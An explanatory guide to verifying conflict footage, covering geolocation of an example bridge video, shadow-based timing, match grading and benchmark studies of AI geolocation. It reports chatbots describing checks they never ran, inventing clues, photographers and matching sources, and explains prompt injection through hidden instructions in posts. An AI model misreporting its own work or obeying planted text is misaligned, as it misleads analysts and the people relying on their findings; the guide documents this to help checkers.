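A video from Tehran shows how much the two answers can differ. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, report that some investigators declared it genuine after matching the buildings and comparing other footage. But AI-detection specialists pointed to local blurring and to the unnatural way the explosion affected people and motorcycles. Nobody disputes that the strike took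 place, so an analyst could report it without the video.

The order of checks matters because the early ones are quick and can settle the question outright.

1. **Find the earliest copy.** Reverse image search tools such as TinEye turn a picture into a kind of fingerprint and look for matches. For a video, the analyst searches several still frames. If a copy of the bridge footage was online last year, it does not show this morning's damage, and no further analysis is necessary. Finding no match proves little, because new footage from a phone has no earlier copies to find.
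2. **Look at the uploader.** Beyond the usual questions about access and track record, the analyst can ask for the original file and for anything else the person filmed. Someone who was standing on the river bank often has a second clip or can describe what was behind the camera.
3. **Compare the content with its context.** The weather, the state of nearby buildings and other people's footage should fit the claimed time. WITNESS staff edited a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, so that it appeared intact and carried a timestamp of 15 October 2025. The building had burned down that July. Gemini used the shadows and street activity to support the false timestamp, and mentioned the fire only when asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now.
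4. **Look for signs of generation.** These include blurred patches, objects that change between frames and movement that breaks the laws of physics.

Signs of AI generation come last because they are the weakest evidence. WITNESS staff warn that public detection tools are often inaccurate, and that the compressed or grainy footage most witnesses upload can hide traces of generation. A tool's "real" verdict should not override an earlier failed check. A match to a real place does not prove that footage is authentic either, since someone can take a genuine video of the bridge and add a hole in the track. Analysts should verify the damage itself, preferably from another angle or with a satellite image.

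Experienced investigators also make mistakes. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, visual investigation teams at major newsrooms and independent groups published findings that sometimes contradicted one another, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* (2026). Corrections and editors' notes followed. If two competent teams disagree about a clip, the analyst should report the disagreement.

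### Asking a chatbot where a photo came from

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten news photos by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real and what its location, date and source were. Of 280 queries, 14 produced the right place, date and photographer. The best model, OpenAI's then-new GPT-5, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

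The chatbots failed in large part because most of them described the picture in words and then searched for those words. One mistook a photo of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one of a kitchen shelled in Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. An ordinary reverse image search compares the pictures themselves and would have led to the published originals.

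Two other findings are more worrying for an analyst. Every model called at least one of the genuine photos AI-generated, sometimes claiming falsely that no news outlet had published it. Microsoft's Copilot also described checks it had not carried out. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have read the file's metadata, run three reverse image searches and consulted copyright records, then concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow.

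WITNESS's tests, some of them from October 2025, found the opposite error. ChatGPT suggested real border crossings as the location of an AI-generated clip presented as CCTV footage from Gaza, and both ChatGPT and Gemini accepted a generated picture of Times Square as genuine. So chatbots of that period could reject real photos and accept fake ones. When WITNESS staff repeated a test on an image with a false Gaza date, the later results were more accurate.

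Those systems are old, so 14 out of 280 can't be used to estimate the error rate of current ones. GPT-5 did better than its predecessor, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real image search and gave links to pages containing the photo. With any model, the analyst can ask for a link to an earlier copy of the photo, open it and compare the two pictures. If there is no link, the chatbot's description of its search is not evidence that it ran one.

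### Text planted to steer a model

Words inside an item can mislead a model even when nobody intended them to. In the Tow Center test, xAI's Grok placed a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia in Venice, Italy, partly because a man in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. WITNESS staff deliberately produced a similar error by adding a street sign in Arabic and some military uniforms to a picture of a Spanish flood rescue. Gemini identified the edited picture as Morocco after the 2023 earthquake.

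A person who expects a model to read their post can put instructions in it, such as to mark the post as irrelevant or describe a damaged bridge as intact. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the analyst's instructions and the post as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The injected instructions may be invisible on screen, such as white text on a white page, so an analyst who opens the post won't see them.

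The analyst can cover a sign or timestamp in a picture and ask the model again. If the answer changes, it depended on that text, which is the easiest part of an image to fake. For a web page or post, the analyst compares what appears on screen with the raw text the model received.

Planted instructions can also make a model discard posts it should keep, and a random sample of the rejects will probably miss such posts if they are rare. If one post in 10,000 contains an instruction to discard it and the model follows it, a sample of 300 rejects will include that post about 3 per cent of the time. It is better to search the entire collection for hidden characters and phrases addressed to a machine. An ordinary text search suits this task because it only matches characters and cannot follow instructions.

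## How a person confirms where an image was taken

To confirm where an image was taken, a person compares fixed features, such as bridge piers, road junctions and ridgelines, with satellite or street-level imagery of a known place. Investigators call this geolocation. Clothing is weaker evidence because people wear it anywhere, and a "Venice Beach" shirt could help mislead someone into placing a flood in Spain in Italy. The reference imagery has to be independent of whoever posted the image. If the bridge video arrives with a map and an arrow, the analyst still has to check the arrow because it is part of the poster's claim.

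### From a list of features to a candidate location

The analyst lists what is in the bridge video before opening a map, because someone who already has a place in mind tends to notice what fits it. The list has a railway bridge on six piers, a river that bends left beyond the bridge, an electricity pylon on the near bank, and a single round silo on the far bank. A parked lorry and some puddles go on a separate list because they may help date the video but can't show where it was filmed.

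Satellite images show the scene from above, so it helps to redraw the view in the original image as a rough plan. Experts use such diagrams, and *GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, 2018) adapted the technique so that untrained volunteers could help an expert search satellite imagery.

The analyst then needs a candidate location to test, and looks for large clues before small ones. Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing where Street View images were taken, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. Once he knows the country, he turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. EBU Spotlight's *Investigative geolocation*, a tutorial for newsrooms from the European Broadcasting Union, teaches the same order after a reverse image search.

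A map search can also produce candidates. Bellingcat (2023) describes its own tool for searching OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers, for places where chosen features stand close together. The analyst could search for every railway bridge with a silo within 500 metres. Volunteers have not mapped everything, so the right bridge may be missing from the results. Finding a candidate can be the slowest part of geolocation. Venkatagiri reports that experts often spend hours or days searching satellite imagery to locate a single image.

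### Matching the bridge video

Suppose the caption names a town that has a railway bridge. The analyst opens a satellite image of the bridge and works through the list. The bridge has six piers. To someone on the west bank looking north-east, the river bends left beyond the bridge. A pylon stands on the west bank and a round silo on the east bank.

The analyst knows that the right features are present, but still has to check their arrangement by working out where the camera was. Twelve seconds into the video, the silo is exactly behind the pylon. On the satellite image, the analyst draws a straight line through both and extends it back across the west bank. The camera must have been somewhere on that line. A few seconds later, from the same spot, the third pier just hides the corner of a brick pump house, which gives a second line. The two lines cross on a footpath by the water, where a person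 could easily have stood. If they had crossed inside a warehouse, the analyst would have had to explain that or give up the match.

Once the analyst has a camera position, they can go through all 40 seconds and ask what else should be visible from there. *Building expertise through UGC verification* describes an early case, a video from the Libyan town of Tiji, which had one main road with one mosque on it. The investigator matched the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall, worked out the likely position of the camera, and then compared the rest of the video with the satellite image. EBU Spotlight also uses measurements, for example to check that the distance between a lamppost and a traffic signal is the same in both images.

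Next the analyst looks for anything that contradicts the match. Some differences have harmless explanations. When Bellingcat used its map search to find a street junction, the fountain in Street View was dry and the corner shop had another name, but the layout was clearly the same. A river can also rise, and a silo can be repainted. An extra pier has no such explanation, and neither does a bend in the opposite direction unless the video has been mirrored. The analyst should check for mirroring first, using any readable lettering.

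A second railway bridge of the same design stands fourteen kilometres upstream. It also has six piers, with a pylon and a silo nearby, so a hurried analyst might have accepted it. But the river bends right there, and the silo is on the same bank as the pylon. No position on either bank reproduces the view in the video, so the analyst excludes the second bridge and writes down why.

Models also confuse places that look alike. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, an account of a Bellingcat test republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, includes a photo of the Dutch beach resort of Noordwijk with a Ferris wheel. Models misidentified it as another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although that wheel is on a pier and the one in the photo is among dunes.

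Ruling out alternative locations can take much longer than finding them. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* recounts a 19-month attempt to locate a video of Ukrainian missile launchers. The best method was to compare the features of each Ukrainian military camp, but many camps were missing or only partly built in the available satellite imagery. Bellingcat had to ask a Ukrainian television producer to check with contacts at the defence ministry.

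A second analyst then repeats the match from the video and the reference imagery, without seeing the first analyst's drawing. The check is stronger if the second analyst is given both bridges and isn't told which one the first analyst chose. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which documents conflict and human rights abuses, has a senior investigator review each finished analysis. This takes less work than a full repetition, but a reviewer who starts from a finished comparison is less likely to think of the other bridge.

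Finally, the analyst records two sets of coordinates, one for the camera and one for the damaged span, which may be 200 metres away. They save a frame from the video next to the satellite image and label each matching feature with the same number in both. EBU Spotlight also asks for the original link, the tools used and a short note on which features confirmed the location.

### What makes a match strong

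Matching features are stronger evidence when few other places have them. Suppose the region has 200 other railway bridges over rivers. One in four has six piers, one in five has a silo across the water, and one in five has a pylon on the near bank. The analyst should then expect 200 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 2 wrong bridges to have all three features. The left bend halves that to one. If only one bridge in fifty would also show the silo behind the pylon and the pump house behind the third pier from a single spot, the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.02. The alignment rules out more bridges than any two of the other features together because it depends on exact positions.

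The multiplication works only if the features are independent. Six piers and a 40-metre gap between them count as one feature if a standard design fixes both. Silos are also more common beside railways than elsewhere, so the analyst has to ask how rare they are near railway bridges rather than in general.

Natural features can be distinctive. Cameroon's government denied that a video of men in uniform shooting blindfolded captives was filmed in the country. According to GIJN, investigators for BBC Africa Eye first matched the line of mountains in the background to one in Google Earth. They then matched a kink in the dirt path, and the buildings beside it, to satellite imagery.

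The date of the reference imagery also matters. A 2019 satellite image without a silo doesn't contradict the video if the owner built the silo in 2021, but it can't support the match either. EBU Spotlight tells journalists to check older images to confirm that a building existed at the time of the event. It also asks for two separate mapping sources. One reason is that providers alter imagery. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest, while other providers' images showed the buildings. Two map services that license the same satellite picture count as one source, so the analyst should compare the capture dates and the suppliers' names.

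When satellite images are too old or blurred, First Draft's *Knowing where to look* recommends finding other photos and videos from the same place. For example, a photo a tourist took of a bridge last summer may show its railings and pump house more clearly than the satellite images do.

### Grades for a location

CIR describes an item as "verified" when investigators have confirmed its location and date with a high degree of confidence. Because this is a single threshold, readers can't tell how far an unverified item fell short. GBIF, an international network for biodiversity data, documents a field for how far someone has checked a record's coordinates, with values such as "requires verification" and "verified by collector". These values show who checked the coordinates, which suits museum specimens, but they don't show how good the match was.

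No published scale grades the strength of a match between an image and a place in general use, so the three grades below are a proposal:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Several independent fixed features match, including at least one distinctive feature or exact alignment. The analyst has found a possible camera position. The reference imagery shows those features as they were at the time. No contradiction remains unexplained. The analyst has looked for similar places and excluded them. A second person has repeated the match. |
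| Probable | Several fixed features match and none contradict, but at least one other requirement for "confirmed" is missing. The analyst says which. |
| Unconfirmed | The place comes from a caption, a general resemblance or a model's suggestion, and nobody has yet matched its fixed features. |

The table sets no minimum number of features because, as the bridge calculation shows, one exact alignment can be stronger evidence than two ordinary features. If a fixed feature contradicts the location and the analyst can't explain the contradiction, the analyst rejects the location without grading it.

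The bridge video's location is graded "probable" until the second analyst has finished, and the officials can be told this if the train can't wait. The grade covers only the location. The video needs separate checks for when it was filmed and whether the damage is real.

### Working out the time from a shadow

Chronolocation means working out when someone took an image. CIR says it often isn't possible, because it needs daylight and a visible shadow. The bridge video has both. The pylon is 10 metres tall, according to the power company, and the tip of its shadow touches the edge of a gravel track. The analyst finds that point on the satellite image and measures 12.3 metres from it to the foot of the pylon. This is more accurate than measuring the shadow in the video, where perspective distorts its length.

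The height of the sun above the horizon, as an angle *h*, follows from the two lengths:

tan *h* = 10 / 12.3 = 0.813, so *h* ≈ 39°

On any given day the sun passes through 39 degrees twice, once on the way up and once on the way down, unless it never gets that high. A standard formula gives the two times:

sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

Here φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's declination, which depends on the date. *H* is the angle the Earth turns, at 15 degrees an hour, between that moment and solar noon, when the sun is highest. If the bridge is at 50 degrees north and the date is 16 April, when the declination is about 10 degrees, *H* is about 38 degrees, or 2 hours 33 minutes. If solar noon falls at 13:00 on local clocks, the two possible times are 10:27 and 15:33. In practice an analyst would get these times from SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any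 place and time.

The direction of the shadow shows which of the two times is right. The shadow would point north-west at 10:27, when the sun is in the south-east, and north-east at 15:33, when the sun is in the south-west. The camera faces north-east, so an afternoon shadow would stretch away from it towards the silo. In the video the shadow falls to the left, which rules out the afternoon.

If the 12.3-metre shadow measurement could be off by a metre either way, the sun was between 37 and 41.5 degrees high, and the time was between about 10:11 and 10:47. That is good enough to check a claim about "this morning". The method is much less accurate around midday, because the sun's height hardly changes then. At solar noon the pylon's shadow would be 8.4 metres long, and an analyst who measured it as 8.9 metres would get 12:04 or 13:56, nearly an hour too early or too late. Sloping ground or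 a leaning pylon causes similar errors.

The analyst also needs to compare the estimated filming time with the time of the post. If the channel published the video at 11:15, a filming time of 10:27 is plausible. If the channel published it at 09:30, either the measurement is badly wrong or somebody filmed the video on an earlier day.

A shadow is poor evidence of the date. On 15 April the pylon's shadow reached 12.3 metres within three minutes of the same clock time, and the sun takes almost the same path in late August. An analyst needs other evidence, such as the weather, the water level or a satellite image from the day before, to tell those dates apart.

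Vegetation is often enough to show that an image was not taken in the season claimed. In November 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the war in Ukraine, used it to check videos of Russian soldiers raising flags in villages that Ukraine had just retaken. Objectiv.tv's *Зеленая листва в конце ноября* (2026) reports that some of the footage showed fresh green leaves and grass, which did not match the vegetation there in mid-November. ISW concluded that the footage came from earlier operations.

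### What a confirmed location can support

ISW depends on geolocation more than most organisations, and its analysts still need a lot of judgment after they have confirmed a place. Foreign Policy's *The Washington Whiz Kids Mapping the War in Ukraine* (2023) describes a day that began with more than 100 online sources, including Telegram and Twitter accounts. A four-person geospatial team located footage and combined it with satellite imagery and NASA's map of fires. By then the front was moving so slowly that the team was arguing over tens or hundreds of metres.

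A geolocated video doesn't show who controls the ground, so ISW has to infer it. Вільне Радіо's *Російські війська просунулися у східній частині Костянтинівки* (2026) reports how ISW did this for Kostiantynivka in late November. Videos showed Russian strikes on positions in the north and east of the city, which ISW took as evidence that Ukrainian troops were there. Another video showed Ukrainian troops firing on Russian positions in the east, which suggested a Russian advance. Both inferences are reasonable, but they assume that the people firing knew who they were firing at.

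Russian soldiers have learned to exploit this kind of mapping. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), since at least September 2025 some have slipped into places that Russia doesn't hold and raised flags there for the camera. The images show the true location but give the false impression that Russia controls it. ISW (2026) responded by mapping infiltrations in a separate layer from verified advances and controlled territory.

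In June 2026, Russian sources began using AI to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of Ukrainian villages. ISW counted at least 35 suspected cases by the end of August, and detection software classified at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. An analyst who geolocates such a video gets the correct village, because the houses are real. ISW therefore advises examining the soldiers and flags more closely than the location. One soldier was impossibly tall and then vanished, and one flag merged into a roof. Geolocation would also fail to detect a faked hole in the bridge's track.

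ISW tries to make its inferences open to challenge. ISW (2023) says that it gives confidence levels where applicable, lists its evidence in footnotes and publishes corrections. After an unauthorised edit to its map, it added a notice that changes made during the day are provisional until a note marks them as final (ISW, 2025). However, some military analysts anonymously told Foreign Policy that ISW was too optimistic about Ukraine's forces, a kind of bias that accurate coordinates would not correct.

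Newsrooms and investigators also differ in how much they record. The visual investigations team at The New York Times publishes its reasoning alongside its conclusions, sometimes in a separate methodology section. Malachy Browne told the Reuters Institute that this openness can also bring in people who know more. *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022), which Bellingcat wrote with lawyers from the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), calls for more detailed records because the findings may be used in court. Investigators log their search terms and run a browser tool that saves every page they visit. Bellingcat and GLAN accept that this is slow and may not suit organisations that need to process a lot of data quickly. Bellingcat uses the method only for formal investigations and does its real-time monitoring separately.

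### What "human-performed" means once a model has proposed the place

Models have become good at suggesting candidates. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, report that the best ones can narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions, though none reliably finds the exact spot. An instruction that geolocation must be "human-performed" could then mean any of three things:

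| Rule | What it costs | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model at any stage | Possibly days of searching, if the caption gives no lead | Avoids any error a model would introduce | The analyst's own, such as a place they never considered |
| A model may propose a place, but a person matches it independently | The matching, plus time lost on wrong proposals | Wrong places, near misses and clues the model invented | A lookalike, if the person stops at the first place that seems to fit |
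| A person approves the model's own comparison | A few minutes | Visible mismatches among the features the model selected | Features the model invented or left out, and unsuitable reference imagery |

A ban on models is hard to define, since ordinary image search tools also use machine learning, and it gives up a lot of speed for little extra safety. A wrong suggestion, like a wrong caption, does no harm if a person then tests it properly. Bellingcat's founder Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), compared AI to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster.

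When a person approves a model's comparison, that confirms much less than it seems to. EBU Spotlight's *The OSINT prompt for AI-powered image geolocation* includes an example, though it isn't intended as a warning. A journalist had a screenshot of a protest with the words "Tel Aviv Museum of" on a building. The journalist put those words into the prompt, and Google's Gemini named the square outside the museum, with "high" confidence. Google Maps confirmed the location. But Gemini listed the Hebrew text and Israeli flags as its strongest evidence, and these would fit a protest anywhere in Israel. It also described the visible text as Hebrew, although the words that identified the museum were in English. Someone who approved that explanation would have been right about the place, but the reasons they approved didn't establish it.

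The model's explanation can also include details that aren't in the picture. Centrum.cz's *AI dokáže z jediné fotky zjistit, kde bydlíte nebo pracujete* cites a 2026 academic study in which even the strongest models sometimes described clues that the photo did not show. For example, if a video shows a bridge with five piers but the model's explanation mentions six, a person who compares only the explanation with a satellite image of a six-pier bridge will approve the match. Counting the piers in the video would reveal the error.

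The middle rule is therefore the sensible meaning of "human-performed". Under it, the model may suggest the town and even which features to look at, but the person has to identify those features in the original video, open the reference imagery themselves, work out the camera position and look for other bridges that fit. EBU Spotlight's general rule supports this reading, since it requires a journalist to verify every fact from an AI using a source other than the AI.

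As with a translation, the analyst should finish their own list of features before opening the model's answer. They should also ask the model for several candidates, so that they have alternatives to rule out. If the model offers only one bridge, the analyst can still search the map for others, which here would take a few minutes and turn up the second bridge upstream.

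## How accurate models are at geolocation

How much time a model saves the analyst depends on how often it suggests the right place. Two organisations measured this in the autumn of 2026 and got similar results. They disagree mainly over what a model has to do to count as good. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published in September, describes the company's best models as "approaching superhuman capabilities" for locating outdoor photos. Bellingcat tested that claim in October and concluded that people are still necessary.

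### Bellingcat's three tests

For the October test, Postma and Ramalho gave each model 52 photos that had never been online, so no model could have seen them, and asked for one set of coordinates per photo. They tested versions of Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral, as well as the open-weight model Kimi, the commercial service GeoSeer, and GeoClip, an older kind of model that predicts locations without generating text.

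Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within one kilometre of the right spot, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. GeoSeer's fast mode refused to answer for four photos and Mistral's model for one, which does a checker less harm than a confident wrong answer.

Ten out of 52 is 19 per cent, but with so few photos the true rate could be from about 11 to 32 per cent. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but they don't affect the main conclusion that no model came close to reliably finding the exact spot. Postma and Ramalho argue that people remain necessary because a wrong location can get people killed in military use and would damage Bellingcat's reputation.

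Bellingcat's earlier tests show how fast the models have improved. In June 2025 it tested 20 models on 25 holiday photos, for a total of 500 trials, and compared them with Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search. Only a few ChatGPT models beat Lens, and only slightly, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). In August 2025 Bellingcat tested 24 models, dropping five of the photos because it had since published them, and Google's AI Mode came first.

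OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse in August than its older o4-mini-high, which had ranked first in June. In one example from GIJN's account, the older model identified a city street correctly, while GPT-5 placed it in the wrong country. OpenAI had by then removed the older model from its menu, so an analyst who tested ChatGPT in July could have had a worse tool in August without choosing to switch.

### Comparisons with expert players

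Anthropic used 6,000 geotagged photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It spread them across the continents and removed those that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search tools or metadata. Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it compared the models with GeoGuessr players, who had been guessing the locations of Street View scenes:

| Who guessed | Images | Median error | Within 1 km |
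|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Flickr | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | Flickr | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Champion Division players (top 0.01%) | Street View | 151 km | not given |
| Master Division players | Street View | 174 km | not given |
| Opus 5 | Flickr | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Flickr | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Flickr | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Gold Division players | Street View | 1,714 km | not given |

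The human figures come from 458 GeoGuessr duels recorded in *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023). Unlike Anthropic's models, the players could turn and move around the scene. But they were playing against the clock, sometimes with only 15 seconds left once an opponent had guessed, and the rounds got harder as a duel went on. We can't tell from the gap between 37 and 151 kilometres how the same players would have done on the Flickr photos with an hour for each.

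As early as 2023, PIGEON, a specialised model built by Haas and colleagues, outperformed Champion Division players and beat a leading professional in six games out of six. Yet on 5,000 test locations, it placed only 5 per cent of its guesses within a kilometre, so it would have been of little use to an analyst who needed to identify a particular bridge in a video.

The gap between people and models is smaller when both see the same scenes. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a Georgia Institute of Technology study, compared models with three expert players, including the world champion Radu Casapu, using 500 Street View scenes. The experts named the right country 97, 97 and 90 per cent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 91 per cent of the time. That model is now old, and Casapu told Georgia Tech in July 2026 that perhaps only a handful of players could still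 outperform the top models.

Experts still outscored models in *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 23 models on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. The comparison favors the humans because it uses the better of two guesses and because they had a map to click on. But they had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps to look around.

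The smallest test produced the most impressive figures. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), describes how its fact-checkers took ten photos, each from a different country, from colleagues' phones and removed the location data. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 390 metres, and placed six photos within a kilometre and seven within 25 kilometres. The median error was 259 kilometres for Gemini's free version and 420 kilometres for DeepSeek's model. The Paper warns that ten photos, tested once, can't settle how good any of these tools is. ChatGPT's six out of ten within a kilometre is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 31 to 83 per cent.

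### How the scoring hides the last few kilometres

Several of these tests use GeoGuessr's points. The company does not publish its rule, but Haas and colleagues worked out an approximate formula from recorded games:

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. The formula suits a game in which most players hope to find the right country, but it barely distinguishes a guess on the right street from one in the next town.

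Bellingcat therefore added a score of its own, which runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Every tenfold reduction in the error earns the same improvement, whether from 500 kilometres to 50 or from 5 kilometres to 500 metres. A simple score of this kind, with endpoints chosen here for illustration, gives 100 points for an error of 10 metres and none for 10,000 kilometres:

score = 100 × (4 − log₁₀ d) / 6

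| Error | GeoGuessr score (out of 5,000) | Illustrative logarithmic score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 14 km | 4,953 | 48 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 38 |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 22 |

The second railway bridge in the earlier example is 14 kilometres upstream from the right one. A model that picked it would score 99 per cent of the available GeoGuessr points, even though the officials would receive a report about the wrong bridge.

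Averages can also mislead. A model would average 4,352 points if it landed 207 kilometres away every time, or if it were exactly right 87 per cent of the time and on the far side of the world for the rest. The second model would be far more useful to an investigator, as long as someone caught the bad guesses. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a study of a newer geolocation method, points out that a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean distance, while the median reflects the typical case. That is how ChatGPT could have the lowest median error in The Paper's test but finish behind GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on total points. Those two were less precise on most photos but more consistent.

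### Why the conclusions differ

The share of photos placed within a kilometre matters most to investigators, and the results were similar in Anthropic's and Bellingcat's tests. The best model in Anthropic's test placed 24 per cent of photos within that distance, and several models in Bellingcat's placed at least 19 per cent. Results were also similar at longer range. Half of the best model's guesses in Anthropic's test fell within 37 kilometres, and the best models in Bellingcat's placed more than half within 25.

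Anthropic compared its models with players who guess quickly from memory. Bellingcat's standard is the finished work of an investigator, who may spend days on one image and produces a camera position that others can check. A model can easily beat the players and still fall well short of the investigator.

The photos and the tools explain some of the remaining differences. Street View scenes always contain a road, and roads have many clues, such as poles and painted lines. GeoGuessr experts also learn to recognise the Street View car and the quality of its camera, which won't help with a witness's phone video. The chatbots in The Paper's test could search the web, unlike the models in Anthropic's test. For a photo of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a pier and then found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boat sheds in one bay.

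Some models also lose points by not answering. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, 46 per cent of all attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points on a second set of 80 locations but 4,419 on those it answered, which means it answered only 28. Its low average was due more to its reluctance to guess than to poor guesses.

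### Clues that aren't in the picture

A model's explanation is a separate output from its guess and is often worse. Talreja and colleagues asked the expert players to write down the evidence behind each location, then compared the resulting 800 explanations with the models'. On a scale where 100 is complete agreement, the experts scored about 57 against each other and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Experts can rely on different clues and all be right, so disagreement alone doesn't prove a mistake.

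The researchers told a language model the correct country and city without showing it the photo, then asked it to write a plausible chain of evidence. These invented explanations scored 18. Two small open-weight models that did see the photos, from the Qwen and Llama families, scored only 22 and 24.

In the weaker explanations, the researchers found that models described signs and buildings that were not in the photo, or treated a common feature as proof of one country. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a roadside post the "most definitive piece of evidence" for Germany in a photo from Czechia. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine but added that a Google Maps search confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to tools. Models also missed small details that the experts used, such as the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama.

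James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he believes the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support it. If he is right, the explanation for even a correct guess can be partly made up, so a fluent explanation is no reason to trust a guess.

An invented match does more harm than an invented clue because it looks like verification. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about circulating claims in February 2026 and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case, a video showed a fire near Glasgow Central station, but Grok said it showed Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, gave a street name, and claimed the video matched footage that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. Looking for that footage would have quickly exposed the error, but an analyst who copied the date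 and street name into a report without checking would have given a false location a convincing source.

### Confident answers with little to go on

Some images contain almost no clues to their location. Haas and colleagues list tunnels, open water, forests, dark scenes and interiors among the hardest for PIGEON. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that web search and longer reasoning did not reliably improve results when a photo had few visual clues. The Paper's fact-checkers suggest one reason is that a model that starts with the wrong place can keep finding material to support it.

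People are poor at predicting which photos will be hard for a model to locate. Before their test, the fact-checkers ranked the ten photos by difficulty. They ranked a photo of a Los Angeles street as the easiest because it showed a bus stop sign and a landmark building, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools came within a kilometre of the correct location for a photo that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle.

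A model's confidence does not reliably match its accuracy. *TimeSpot* (2026) measures the average gap between the two, known as expected calibration error. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 2.1 percentage points when it named the continent and 5.4 when it named the country. For a large Qwen model, the gap grew from 7.6 to 12.5 points. All the models tested were systematically overconfident. Newer models may be better calibrated, but the wider gap at country level is a bad sign for anyone who needs to locate something as specific as a bridge.

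Training can make a model's confidence scores more accurate on average. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give separate confidence scores for what they saw and what they inferred from it, and report better calibration on 13 benchmarks. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a model trained this way. When the researchers varied parts of the reasoning that came before the score, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 70 to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 64 to 73 per cent for the untrained model. Both results can be true, because a score can be about right on average and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer rests on anything in the image.

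### Regions and training data

Accuracy also depends on the photo's location. Qian and colleagues found scores up to 42.7 per cent higher in some regions than in others. PIGEON's median error was below 10 kilometres in the most densely populated fifth of its test locations and rose as population density fell. Street View has little or no coverage of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so benchmarks made from its images hardly test those places.

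Models can also be biased toward famous places. One of Anthropic's test photos showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it, but the weaker Sonnet 5 chose Wellington because New Zealand has a better-known pub of that name. Opus 5 also considered the New Zealand pub before it answered Melbourne.

A model tested on old public photos may remember the answers. Anthropic repeated its test with photos from after the models' training data ended, and the results were similar. Mao and colleagues compared how models did on the broadcast championship rounds and on locations the researchers had chosen themselves. Nineteen of the 23 models did better on the new locations, so memory of the broadcasts probably didn't raise their scores.

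But even if a particular photo wasn't in a model's training data, other photos of the same place may have been. Haas and colleagues found that in four standard photo benchmarks, between 58 and 77 per cent of the images came from within 100 metres of an image in the training data. Their general-purpose model placed 10 to 15 per cent of those benchmarks' photos within a kilometre of the correct location. On a fifth benchmark, where only 8 per cent of locations overlapped, it placed 0.7 per cent that closely. The overlap is only part of the explanation, because the fifth set consisted of Street View scenes, which that model had never trained on. Still, the bridge video is more like the fifth set than like a collection of tourist photos.

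### Could people stop confirming locations?

The case for dropping human confirmation is stronger than it was a year ago. The best models guess locations more accurately and much faster than nearly anyone, and Casapu expects their consistency to make them hard to beat. People also make mistakes when they compare images. If the model is right more often than the analyst, the analyst's check may seem only to slow the work down.

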